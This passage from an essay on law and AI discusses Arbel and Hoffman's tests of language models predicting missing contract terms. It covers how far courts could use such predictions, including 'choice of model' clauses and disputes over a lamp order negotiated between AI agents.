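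Arbel and Hoffman also tested whether the models were reading the contracts. Given only a contract's title, the models were still 68% accurate, so much of their success came from knowing what such deals usually contain. When the contracts were rewritten to favour the other side, accuracy was 60%. A model that ignored the text would have done badly on these, so the models must have used some of it. In another test, on 119 recent contracts, the six models averaged 87%. All six missed the same five, each of which reversed a usual commercial or legal rule, and on two of the five they all gave the same wrong answer.

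This is good evidence that a long contract between people reveals a lot about its missing parts. The lamp order is a much harder case because its nine words give a model little to work from except what is normal. The hidden clauses were also terms that both sides had agreed to, whereas the buyer and the supplier never agreed on what a unit was. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that we can learn little from their test about points on which the parties disagreed or would have disagreed.

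A model's prediction could still help at an earlier step. If several models, given the order and the facts of the trade, nearly always took "units" to mean single lamps, that would suggest the supplier had reason to know the buyer's reading. Arbel and Hoffman would treat such predictions as ordinary evidence. The side offering a prediction would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, and the other side could run its own. Adding models would help less than it seems to, because their errors are strongly correlated. A judge's model might also misread the order in the same way as one of the agents.

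They suggest that firms name a model in the contract, in a "choice of model" clause, so that nobody can pick a favourable one after a dispute begins. Both sides could run the draft through that model before signing to see how it would resolve each gap. If the supplier's agent saw "2,000 single lamps" in the result, it could object while the deal was still open. If the agent said nothing, a court would have to decide whether it had accepted the prediction or had only avoided an argument.

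Arbel and Hoffman concede that all of this assumes people wrote the contract. A model can infer the hidden terms from the visible ones because both come from the same human bargain. In a contract between agents, a model may be just as good at predicting the missing words, but the prediction would no longer reflect what any person intended. They suggest that courts might look for intent in the principals' instructions instead, and treat prompts as they now treat evidence of earlier negotiations.

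A court could use the instructions each firm gave its agent as evidence of what people intended, but these may not cover the disputed term either. A mandate to "buy at reasonable terms", for example, doesn't define a unit. Researchers could measure how often a model's predictions miss what the firms intended by having two agents negotiate from detailed mandates, hiding a term, and comparing the model's prediction with what both principals had asked for. Nobody seems to have done this yet. Until someone does, a prediction about a contract between agents is mainly evidence of what is usual, and a court that relied on it would put the loss on whichever firm had meant something else.
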